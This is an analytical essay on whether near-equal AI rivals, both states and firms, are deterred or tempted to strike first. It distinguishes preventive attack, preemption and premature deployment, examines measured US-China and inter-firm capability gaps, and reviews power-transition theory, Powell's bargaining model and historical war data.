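# Stability and First-Strike Incentives Among Nearly Equal AI Powers

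## The question and the terms it needs

Stability among nearly equal AI powers is a problem in international security and AI governance. The powers are states or firms whose advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about equally capable. Being so close may keep them from acting against one another, or it may push them to act. People who study the problem take most of their terms from older work on arms races, preventive war and nuclear deterrence. Some of those terms fit AI badly, so they need careful definition before they are used in arguments about it.

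Suppose a leading state's best AI system can do things in March that a follower's will manage only in July. Each government has a rough idea of the gap, and each is developing a successor system. Some advisers in both capitals expect the successor to be another useful product for the army and the economy. Others expect it to speed up AI research so much that nobody will ever catch whoever runs it first. Neither government knows which advisers are right. What should the leader do with its four-month lead, and how should the follower respond to it?

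One answer is that the two will deter each other. The follower is only a little behind, so it can do nearly everything the leader can and could answer an attack with similar force. There is also little to win, since the lead may change hands again within the year. This reasoning comes from nuclear strategy. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes the condition that Cold War strategists hoped for: neither side could wipe out the other's nuclear forces by attacking first, and the victim could always retaliate with enough force to make the attack senseless. That argument requires only the ability to retaliate, which a much weaker power might have. In the AI version, the follower's closeness to the leader is a reason to think it has that ability.

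The rival answer draws the opposite conclusion from the same four-month lead. If the next system decides the contest, four months may be long enough to win it, so the leader should use its lead before it runs out in July. The follower can work this out too, and its position is worse. Once the leader's new system is running, resistance may be hopeless, so the follower would have to make any move against the project before then. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on such problems. In one of them, Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, argues that Cold War deterrence took a long time to stabilize, whereas AI could transform a strategic position within weeks or months, or leaders could believe that it was about to.

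Both answers are compatible with the same estimate of the gap, but they differ on how much advantage a lead of a few months would give, and on how much each government thinks it would give. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress towards it.

### The gap, and what may lie beyond it

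Near-peer powers are rivals close enough in capability that either could plausibly take or regain the lead. The two states above are near-peers, but a state that is five years behind and has no prospect of getting the chips it needs is not.

The time lead and the capability ratio both describe the distance between the leader and the follower, but they can move in opposite directions. The time lead is how many months the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today (four in the example, which is an illustration and not an estimate of any present lead). The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment, on a stated measure. If capability on that measure doubles every *D* months, and the follower travels the leader's path *L* months later, the ratio is 2 to the power *L*/*D*. With a doubling time of eight months, a four-month lead gives a ratio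 of about 1.4. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, and the follower meanwhile closes to within three months, the ratio rises to 8 even though the time lead has shrunk. A claim that "the gap is closing" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which gap. The ratio also depends on the measure chosen, because an easy test on which both systems score near the top will show a ratio close to one even if the systems differ greatly in other ways.

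The advisers in the example disagree about whether some threshold lies just ahead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Kreps and colleagues find that most of the definitions in their edited volume describe AI that performs at or above human level on a general range of tasks that matter, with some autonomy. Mueller's definition adds a capacity for self-improvement. If AGI is defined to include that capacity, rapid further progress is close to being part of what the term means; otherwise, that progress needs a separate argument.

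Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap could be like the one between people and frogs. The fast route to superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems could contribute to this process by improving the design and manufacture of chips, as well as by improving software.

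The most extreme kind of advantage is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. That is a very high standard, but people often speak as if any large advantage met it. Mueller lists four powers that advocates of AGI have argued it could give a state: military and cyber attack that other states cannot stop, defences that make the state invulnerable, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A state could have explosive growth and still be unable to find a rival's submarines. An adviser who says that the next system will "settle the contest" needs to say whether that means domination or only a large advantage.

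### Three acts that all pass for "preemption"

In writing about AI, "striking first" can mean any of three things, and writers use "preemption" for all of them.

A state makes a preventive attack to stop power from shifting against it in the future. For example, the follower might wreck the leader's data centres in April because it expects to be helpless by August. The leader might also attack the follower's data centres to keep its lead. Mueller deliberately defines the term loosely. Besides missile strikes, he includes cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats against chip factories, power lines, AI models or the people who build them.

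Two further terms are needed to explain why such an attack might tempt a government that would prefer peace. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can gain by force what it will be unable to gain later. For the follower, it runs from now until the leader's new system is working. The two sides could instead strike a bargain in which the leader promises to share the benefits and leave the follower alone, and the follower does not attack. This may fail because of a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to honour it once stronger. Even if the leader is sincere when it makes the promise, the follower has to consider whether anything will make the leader keep it once the new system is working.

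A state makes a preemptive strike, by contrast, because it believes that the enemy's own attack is imminent. For example, the leader might see the follower's missile units leaving their bases, conclude that they will fire within hours, and hit them first. In *Striking First*, a study of American security policy, Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) distinguish a preemptive attacker, which wants to strike first rather than second, from a preventive attacker, which wants to fight sooner rather than later. Their main example of preemption is Israel's opening attack in the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel launched to avert an assault by its neighbours, and they think it may be the only unambiguous case in a century. Their example of prevention is Germany in 1914, whose leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

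A state's motive for striking is preemptive if it expects to be attacked should it wait, and preventive if it expects only to be weaker later. Even an alarming training run by a rival is therefore no ground for a preemptive strike, because a training run is not an attack. Brundage, though, uses "preemptive war" for military action to keep another state from achieving or deploying AI that looks like an intolerable future threat. That is prevention, and Mueller calls it that two chapters later in the same volume. *Striking First* records an earlier case of this loose usage, in which the American National Security Strategy of 2002 stretched "preemption" to cover attacks on threats that had not yet fully formed.

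A state deciding whether to preempt needs to know what its enemy intends now, while a state considering prevention needs to forecast the enemy's capabilities and intentions years from now. According to *Striking First*, international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones, which makes them more politically damaging for the attacker. Better warning and a working hotline help a state that fears an imminent attack, but they do little for one that fears falling behind permanently.

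Some attacks are partly preventive and partly preemptive. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The danger it feared was years away, but it believed its chance to remove that danger was about to end. *Striking First* treats this as a long-term threat with a short deadline, and uses "anticipatory attack" to cover both kinds. An AI project could easily produce the same mixture. Once engineers have copied a finished model to a dozen sites, destroying the building where they trained it achieves little, so a government with a purely preventive motive might have only days to decide whether to attack.

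The remaining act is preemptive deployment, which means releasing or using a technology early so that a rival does not do so first. A firm that had planned to test a model until June puts it on sale in April because it expects a competitor to launch in May. An army hands the choice of targets to half-tested software because it thinks the other army is about to do the same. The hurried party gives up time for checking, and any harm comes through accidents and through the rival's decision to hurry as well. Brundage's warnings about competitive "corner-cutting" describe much the same behaviour. Because nobody is attacked, the question of self-defence and the threat of retaliation do not arise. Evidence that states rarely start preventive wars is therefore of very little use for predicting how often they, or firms, will deploy too soon.

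### Stable in a crisis, unstable in a race

"Stability" also has more than one meaning. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building up faster than the other. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Kurita defines strategic stability between nuclear powers by combining conditions of these two kinds. This usage is common, but Acton (2013) observes in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that proponents of strategic stability have never settled on a single definition.

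Crisis stability between nuclear powers depends heavily on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines that the enemy cannot find are the usual example. Schelling pointed out that when both sides' forces are vulnerable, fear alone can push them toward war. Each side worries that the other will strike and knows that the other is worrying too, which strengthens the case for going first even if neither wants a war. Acton adds that bad advice, panic and misreading can destabilize a crisis even when both sides' weapons are secure and neither has a military reason to strike first.

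The Cold War of the 1970s shows how crisis stability can exist without arms-race stability. By then the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack by the other, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Yet the Soviet Union kept adding to its forces long after it had secured its ability to retaliate, and many Americans concluded that it wanted superiority. If Moscow did expect to gain by outbuilding the United States, the arms race was unstable. Acton would object to calling this arms-race instability. His narrower definition covers a build-up only when the builder fears that its opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first, and he thinks the Soviet Union had other reasons as well. He regards the two kinds of instability as the same problem over different lengths of time. A state afraid for its weapons may fire them within minutes, put them on alert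 within hours, move them within months or build more over several years.

The broader definition is more useful for AI because states have many reasons to build that have nothing to do with fear of attack. The leader and the follower might both have submarines that no AI could find, which would make a large war between them pointless, and each might still profit from every extra data centre. Equals could therefore deter each other in a crisis and still race to build. Nuclear weapons also may not protect the data centres themselves, because a state that lost them to sabotage might not fire its missiles in response. Mueller expects that some attacks would be too small, or too hard to trace, to bring a nuclear reply. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme for deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, would rely on attacks of this kind.

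### What a state can do and a firm cannot

So far the rivals have been states. Rival AI companies face a similar predicament, with a small lead, a nervous follower and uncertainty about the next system, but they have very different options for responding to it. Many accounts of an AI race nonetheless switch between states and companies within a paragraph, as if OpenAI stood to Anthropic as the United States stands to China.

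A state has armed forces and spies, and if it bombs a data centre, no court can force it to stop. A firm acts under law, and its own government could prosecute it for breaking into a competitor's servers to ruin a training run. Mueller allows in a footnote for attacks by AI companies on their commercial rivals, but companies ordinarily compete through earlier releases, lower prices, better salaries for their rivals' engineers, lawsuits and lobbying. Striking first will therefore nearly always mean preemptive deployment among firms, while among states it can mean any of the three acts.

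The commitment problem is also much worse between states than between firms. Firms can sue over a broken contract, but states have no higher authority to enforce a bargain once one of them has grown strong enough to want better terms. A firm that falls behind may lose customers, investors or its independence, but it does not face conquest, and its staff will find other work.

Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states still affect each other. The data centres that a hostile state would want to destroy may belong to companies. Sarah Kreps, in the collection she wrote with colleagues, worries that a company's misstep could set off an escalation that no government had chosen. A foreign government might take a product launch meant to beat a competitor by three weeks as evidence that the decisive system has arrived. Brundage assumes for simplicity that companies generally cooperate with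 their host governments, and he concedes that further kinds of crisis become possible without this assumption.

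## How large the leads are, and what a lead would have to be worth

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese AI models about half a year behind the best American ones. The estimates measure different things, though, and a few observers think China has already caught up. The gaps among the leading American firms are much smaller, often only weeks. The value of such leads depends on how fast capability is growing and on what the leader could do with its advantage before the rival caught up.

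### The measured gaps

The most careful direct comparison of the two countries comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since an American model first scored higher. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The data end in December 2025.

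Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed models since January. This figure measures the gap between open and closed models, though it is often taken as a measure of the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps resemble each other because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI has released an open model too, and Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only as a service. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the open-closed gap would grow even though China would be no weaker.

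The four-month lag also depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag becomes six months. Open models were 8 index points behind on average over the same period. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The lag is hard to measure partly because models arrive in steps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An analyst can match the follower with the next leading model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend, and each choice gives a different lag.

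The choice of tests matters even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI works for one of the two rivals, so some caution is warranted, but it committed to its tests in advance, included two that were not public, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on one public test. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the private ones deserve more weight.

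The gap in hacking ability may matter most to a defence ministry. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had put open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

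The case for Chinese parity rests largely on Kimi K3, which the Beijing firm Moonshot released in July 2026. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, "China has caught up in frontier AI". On one widely used general index, K3 trailed only the two newest American models. It did much worse at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained full power to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20. The testers used few benchmarks and called their results preliminary, but differences of this size are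 hard to reconcile with parity.

Some sources also express near-parity as a percentage gap. The Next Web (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. The Stanford figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between scores means very little. By the usual rating formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The two models are therefore close in user preference, but nobody can convert that margin into a lead in months.

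The latest overviews again put the American lead at roughly half a year. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Counting models that American firms have not yet released would add about two months, according to ChinaTalk, because Chinese firms tend to release theirs sooner. The gap may also be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that it could reach nine months as American export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

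Leads among American firms are far shorter. On the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the leader changed four times in under four months. Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, lost it on 11 December, regained it on 19 February and lost it again on 5 March. Google was about 3.5 points ahead when it first took the lead, the later margins were about one point or less, and the error ranges overlapped every time. These firms are near-peers in the full sense because they take the lead from one another. China's case is less clear. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so China had shown that it could follow closely but not yet that it could overtake.

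### From months to a ratio

These measurements all give the lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the lag stays constant. If it does, the capability ratio is again 2 to the power *L*/*D*, where *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time. A four-month lag is then a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month.

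| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 13 months | 3.1 | 9.5 | 8,192 |

The alarming figures in the last column would take time to appear after a change of pace, because the exponent is the number of doublings the leader has made in the past *L* months. If the leader switches overnight from four-month doublings to monthly ones and the follower stays four months behind, the ratio is 2 on the first day, about 5.7 after two months and 16 only after four. The follower therefore has some warning if it can see the leader speeding up.

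According to Epoch AI, the growth rate on its index nearly doubled starting in April 2024, so a lag of a given length now spans nearly twice as many points as before. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that K3 is about six months behind, and also says that the gap is fewer months than it was, "but the months are denser now."

The formula requires a quantity that can meaningfully double, and points on an index can't. A model that scores 160 is not 7 percent more capable than one that scores 150, just as 16 degrees is not 7 percent hotter than 15. The number of problems a system solves per dollar would work, as would the length of the tasks it can finish. Another possibility is the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which roughly triple with each 200 points on CAISI's scale. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored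 800, so the American model's odds are about twelve times as good. A ratio of success rates is equally correct but can be much smaller. On one of the tests behind those scores, a set of hard science questions, the two models got 96 and 90 percent, a ratio of 1.07.

### What a ceiling does to a lead

The ratio on the science test is so small partly because nobody can score above 100 percent. Some real tasks have limits too. A navy, for example, cannot find more submarines than there are. As the leading system approaches such a limit, its lead shrinks even if the follower never speeds up.

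The logistic curve, 1/(1+e^-t), is a simple model of this. It rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out just below 1. Suppose the follower is always one unit of time behind the leader on the same curve. When the leader is at t = -5, near the bottom, its capability is about 2.7 times the follower's. At t = 0, halfway up, the ratio is about 1.9, and at t = 5 it is 1.01. The difference in capability is small at both ends and largest around the middle, where it reaches almost a quarter of the full range. The leader would therefore have its best chance to use its lead partway up, and would have less reason to fear the follower or to hurry once both were near the top.

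Whether the fading matters depends on how the AI is used. At t = 5 the leader succeeds 99.3 percent of the time and the follower 98.2 percent, which is a very small difference for a single task. But if an operation has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, the leader completes it about 51 percent of the time and the follower about 16 percent, a threefold lead even though both are near the ceiling on each step. Long cyber operations are somewhat like this, although real attackers can often retry a failed step.

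Nobody knows where the ceiling on overall AI capability lies, or whether it is near enough to matter. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that chip production and algorithms both have many orders of magnitude of improvement left. If so, progress could level off long after the contest was over. Reaching a ceiling also would not undo what a leader had already done before then.

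### What would make a lead decisive

Bostrom's standard, complete world domination, is much higher than military superiority. Mateusz, in work for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that advocates of an AI race conflate several claims, including that an AI system conferring such an advantage is possible in theory, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing remains the best policy once rivals respond. Of these, a measured lead bears on the second, which requires that the lead last and that it turn into military power faster than the rival can copy, steal or counter the technology.

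#### The lead lasts

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) depended on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project can finish before the second has properly begun, so the two are unlikely to overlap. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Delaney's version allows for a slower transition, in which a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one side has automated AI research. He adds that the size of the gap is what matters, since there is no finish line at which arriving a week early brings supremacy.

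Automation would not lengthen that gap if each side's progress depended only on how good its own AI already was, and in the same way for both. A follower four months behind would stay four months behind throughout the explosion. The ratio between the two sides' capabilities would soar, because each month would bring more progress, but the time lead would grow only if the follower also had less of something else, such as chips.

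ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The institute calculates from the past relation between computing power and capability that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that one American firm, Anthropic, spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as two Chinese competitors combined. Anthropic claims that tighter American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would profit from such a policy, but the lower end of its range is close to the institute's figure.

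The same figures also show that extra computing power adds little time to a lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if the lead grows by the same amount with each doubling, one more doubling would add a little over three months to the American lead. Mateusz objects, more basically, that nobody knows what conditions self-improving AI needs or where its limits are. The premise is fairly safe in a weak form, since the United States has stayed ahead of China for years, but it has so far been false for individual firms, which lose first place within weeks.

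#### The lead becomes military power

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how large the effect could be. Suppose that from 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and a fleet of missile submarines designed to stay hidden for decades would be obsolete before the last boat entered service. At that pace, a follower seven months behind would be missing what used to be 70 months of progress, or nearly six years. This is the best argument that a lead that looks trivial today could matter a great deal. However, the tenfold figure is an illustrative assumption, and the paper makes no forecast.

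A country that knows how to find submarines would also have to put sensors in the sea. Several of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that adoption of AI would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The paper concedes that the enormous output of America's AI chips had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were too weak or because nobody had learned how to use them.

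A lead can survive slow adoption, because the follower has to adopt the technology too. If the leader is *L* months ahead in AI and needs *A* months to turn a new capability into working forces, and the follower needs *B*, the leader's military lead is *L* + *B* - *A* months. If both take equally long, the leader keeps its full lead but gets it later. A seven-month lead disappears if the leader's armed forces take seven months longer than the follower's to put the same system to use. A difference of that size between two military bureaucracies would not be surprising. A small lead in AI is therefore a poor guide to which side will be stronger in the field, unless adoption becomes very fast.

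Even great military superiority may not be enough to dominate an opponent. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political result it wanted. He also cites the few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have used stone-age weapons to repel attempts at contact. The island is weak evidence, since outsiders have little to gain there and chose not to use force. The wars are better evidence, but they mostly concern how much the stronger side would have to sacrifice to win. Delaney calls an advantage decisive if the holder is almost certain to achieve its aims, and overwhelming if it can also do so with almost no sacrifice. A state might decline to use an advantage that is decisive but not overwhelming.

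#### Nothing catches up in time

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American firms have proven, and buy training data a few months after the leaders, at a much lower price. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation alone makes up about six and a half of the 13 months by which China should trail because of its shortage of computing power. The remaining lag matches the gap that Epoch measured, but the evidence on distillation is thin and the estimate relies on a few experiments.

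A follower can copy a leading model through distillation only if it can see what that model produces. American firms now hide their models' detailed reasoning, and Anthropic reports early signs that this has cut the data copiers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around the new barriers. In programming, they can still learn from the finished code and the model's actions, which stay visible. A government that believed it had a decisive system would presumably not sell access to it. That would end distillation, so China's past success at following may be a poor guide to the case that matters most.

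A follower could still steal the leader's model. Delaney thinks that stealing a finished model deep into an intelligence explosion might prevent a large lead from ever opening. The stolen model would be as good as the leader's, but with a sixteenth of the chips, the follower could run far fewer copies of it and so do far less research or hacking.

A follower can also reduce the leader's advantage without matching its AI. It can repair the software flaws that the leader's AI would exploit, disconnect vital systems from the internet, or rely on a nuclear arsenal it already has. Delaney considers nuclear weapons the main reason to doubt that even an early superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, although whether AI could disarm a nuclear power is a large, separate question. These measures don't need to work perfectly, because the follower only needs to survive as an independent power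 until it has a comparable system. However, the leader might use its superior AI to hinder the follower's research, which would lengthen the lead.

Very fast progress supports the first premise and part of the third, because it makes a lead of a few months worth more and leaves less time for copying. But it works against the second premise, because factories, ships and sensors take years to build, and a seven-month lead could end before the first new weapon was built. For a short lead to be decisive, either industry would have to grow explosively along with software, or the leader would need a route to power that requires hardly any building, the obvious candidate being cyberattack. At doubling times of four to eight months, by contrast, a seven-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 2 to 3.5, which is a real advantage but very far from world domination.

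## Whether equal power keeps the peace

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states of roughly equal power are more likely to keep the peace or to fight. The debate concerns national power as a whole, of which AI is so far only a part. The two main theories lead to opposite predictions.

### Two theories of equality

According to balance-of-power theory, equality restrains both sides. A government that cannot expect to win has little reason to start a war. It also has to limit its demands, because an equally strong opponent can refuse them. If one state becomes much stronger, it will be tempted to use its superiority, so the stronger state is the likely aggressor. Most versions of the theory assume several great powers, which form and break alliances so that no group can overwhelm the rest, but some need only two. *Stability and the Distribution of Power*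 (Powell 1996) cites Quincy Wright, who expected great instability between two states unless they were very nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross.

Power-transition theory predicts the opposite. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981) describe world politics as a pyramid with one dominant nation at the top. That nation and its supporters built the international order and take most of its benefits. A country that grows strong later finds the benefits already shared out. It has to accept this while it is weak, but once it has nearly caught up, it can hope to take by force what the dominant nation will not concede. War is therefore most likely when a dissatisfied challenger is drawing level, and the challenger is the likely aggressor even though it is still weaker. A large gap keeps the peace because the dominant nation can get its way without fighting and the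 weaker one would be foolish to attack.

The theory thus requires dissatisfaction as well as parity. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* describes parity as the opportunity for war and a negative view of the status quo as the willingness. Two equals that both like the existing order should be safe, and the standard example is Britain's acceptance of America's rise around 1900. According to the same article, however, researchers have defined and measured dissatisfaction poorly. This is a serious weakness because it is easy to call a challenger dissatisfied once it has gone to war.

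The theories also disagree about where power comes from. In balance-of-power theory, a state's own resources are nearly fixed, so it gains strength mainly by adding allies or breaking up its opponent's alliances. Organski and Kugler trace power to a country's own economic and political development, which is faster in some countries than in others. AI capability fits their account better because it comes mostly from a country's own firms, engineers and data centres, and it changes within months. However, the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips.

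### The mismatch between power and benefits

Powell argues that each theory relies on only one of two opposing effects. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, which favours peace, but its rival knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. Nobody can tell from verbal reasoning alone which effect is larger, so Powell built a mathematical model of the bargaining.

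In Powell's model, two states share a territory and take turns proposing new ways to divide it. Each can accept the other's proposal, refuse it and make another, or attack. The winner of a war takes everything, but both sides bear a cost of fighting. For either state, let *p* be its chance of winning, *q* the share it holds now, and *c* its cost of fighting as a fraction of the territory's value. War is worth *p* - *c* to it on average, so it would rather fight than keep the present division if *p* - *c* is greater than *q*. Powell calls such a state dissatisfied, and at most one of the two states can be dissatisfied.

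In the model, war happens only because the satisfied state doesn't know how much its rival would lose by fighting. If it knew, it would concede just enough to prevent an attack. A large concession gives away territory that the state might have kept, while a small one may provoke a rival that is more willing to fight than it seemed.

Suppose first that power and territory are both split 50:50. Each state could expect half the territory from a war, minus its losses from the fighting, and it already has half. Neither gains by attacking, so the risk of war is zero.

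If power stays at 50:50 but one state holds 80 percent of the territory, the poorer state has 20 percent and could expect 50 percent from a war, before costs. It will attack if its cost of fighting is below 0.3 and the richer state concedes nothing. In Powell's main example, each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance of that attack is 30 percent. If the richer state's own cost, *c*, is below 0.4, it does better to concede nothing and accept this risk. If *c* is above 0.4, its best offer raises the poorer state's share to *c*/2 and cuts the risk to (1 - *c*)/2. With a cost of 0.6, it raises the poorer state's share to 30 percent and runs a 20 percent risk. Averaged over all the costs the richer state might have, the risk of war is 21 percent.

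The general formula for the risk is *d* - *d*², where *d* is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share of the territory. Once *d* exceeds one half, the risk stays at 25 percent. When power is split 80:20, the risk is zero if the territory is also split 80:20, because *d* is zero, but it is 21 percent again if the territory is split 50:50. In this model, equal and unequal power can therefore each be safe or dangerous.

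The 21 percent figure depends on the assumption about costs, so it is not a forecast. The finding that risk is lowest when the division of benefits matches the division of power is much more robust. Powell shows that it holds whatever each side believes about the other's costs, as long as neither state likes taking risks. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* provides some empirical support for the related idea that when the weaker of two states holds land both claim, growth in the stronger state's power makes conflict more likely.

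For the United States and China, the benefits in dispute might include influence over Taiwan, access to markets and a say in international rules. If China's share of these lagged far behind its power, the model would imply a risk of war even at perfect parity, which American concessions would reduce. But Powell assumes that the terms of a deal don't affect the balance of power. A deal over advanced chips would violate that assumption, since the chips would make China stronger in the next round of bargaining. Powell also holds power fixed, which leaves out the commitment problem.

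Powell's model also assumes that any forcible change to the status quo means war. In James Fearon's model, which Powell describes for comparison, one state can change the status quo on its own, and the other must then accept the change or fight. The probability of war in that model does not depend on the distribution of power. A government that switches on a powerful new AI system without asking anyone is arguably closer to Fearon's case than to Powell's. Under either model, equal power alone would not make the two states safe.

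### The historical record

The most quoted figure in this debate comes from *Destined for War* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He listed 16 occasions over five centuries on which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. He called the pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens.

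The list is open to attack because it relies so much on judgement. Allison includes the Pacific war between Japan and the United States, although Japan's economy in 1941 was a fraction of America's and was in no position to overtake it. He includes the Cold War as a peaceful case, although the Soviet economy never caught up either. Some entries cover rivalries that lasted many decades, long enough that a war was likely anyway. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) cites a count of 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with a great power on each side, or one every seven and a half years. Allison's 75 percent means little without the rate of war between great powers that were not trading places, which he does not supply.

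Organski and Kugler made this kind of comparison for pairs of leading powers, over periods of roughly 20 years starting in 1860. They measured power by national output and counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output.

| Relation between the two powers | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
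| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five wars fall in the bottom row, but half the overtakings were peaceful, and there are only 20 cases. If the five wars had fallen at random among the 16 equal pairs, all of them would be in the overtaking group about 6 percent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since one world war can put several pairs of states in the right-hand column.

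Later researchers used much larger samples. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined every pair of states in the world from 1816 to 1965 and tested several suspected causes of war together. Six conditions were associated with war between a pair. Sharing a border mattered most, and the absence of an overwhelmingly stronger state came fifth. That fifth condition is much looser than parity, because a pair in which one state is twice as strong as the other also meets it. Bremer's result is therefore better evidence that extreme inequality is safe than that equality is dangerous.

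Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, studied the group most like today's AI rivals. He argued that earlier researchers had distorted the evidence by overlooking geography and alliances, and by mixing balances of power with balances of terror. After correcting for these problems, he found very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that had a dispute. This finding covers only whether a dispute turns into a war, so equal powers might still have fewer disputes to begin with.

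Studies disagree about whether equal power makes war more or less likely. Among the older studies that Powell lists, one found equality safer, two found preponderance safer, and another found equality safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. Two more found no significant relation. Powell suspects that the results conflict partly because researchers ignored how the two sides had divided the benefits. Size also matters, since two small neighbours and two superpowers can have the same ratio of power but very different chances of war. Hegre argues in *Gravitating toward War* that large, powerful countries fight more because they have both the means and the incentive, and that most studies fail to account for this properly.

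Most of the evidence on pairs of states still suggests that parity is dangerous. *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* reports that many independent studies of pairs suggest that parity is linked to war, while studies of the whole international system have found no consistent link. According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), however, there is still no consensus.

### Why equals might misjudge each other

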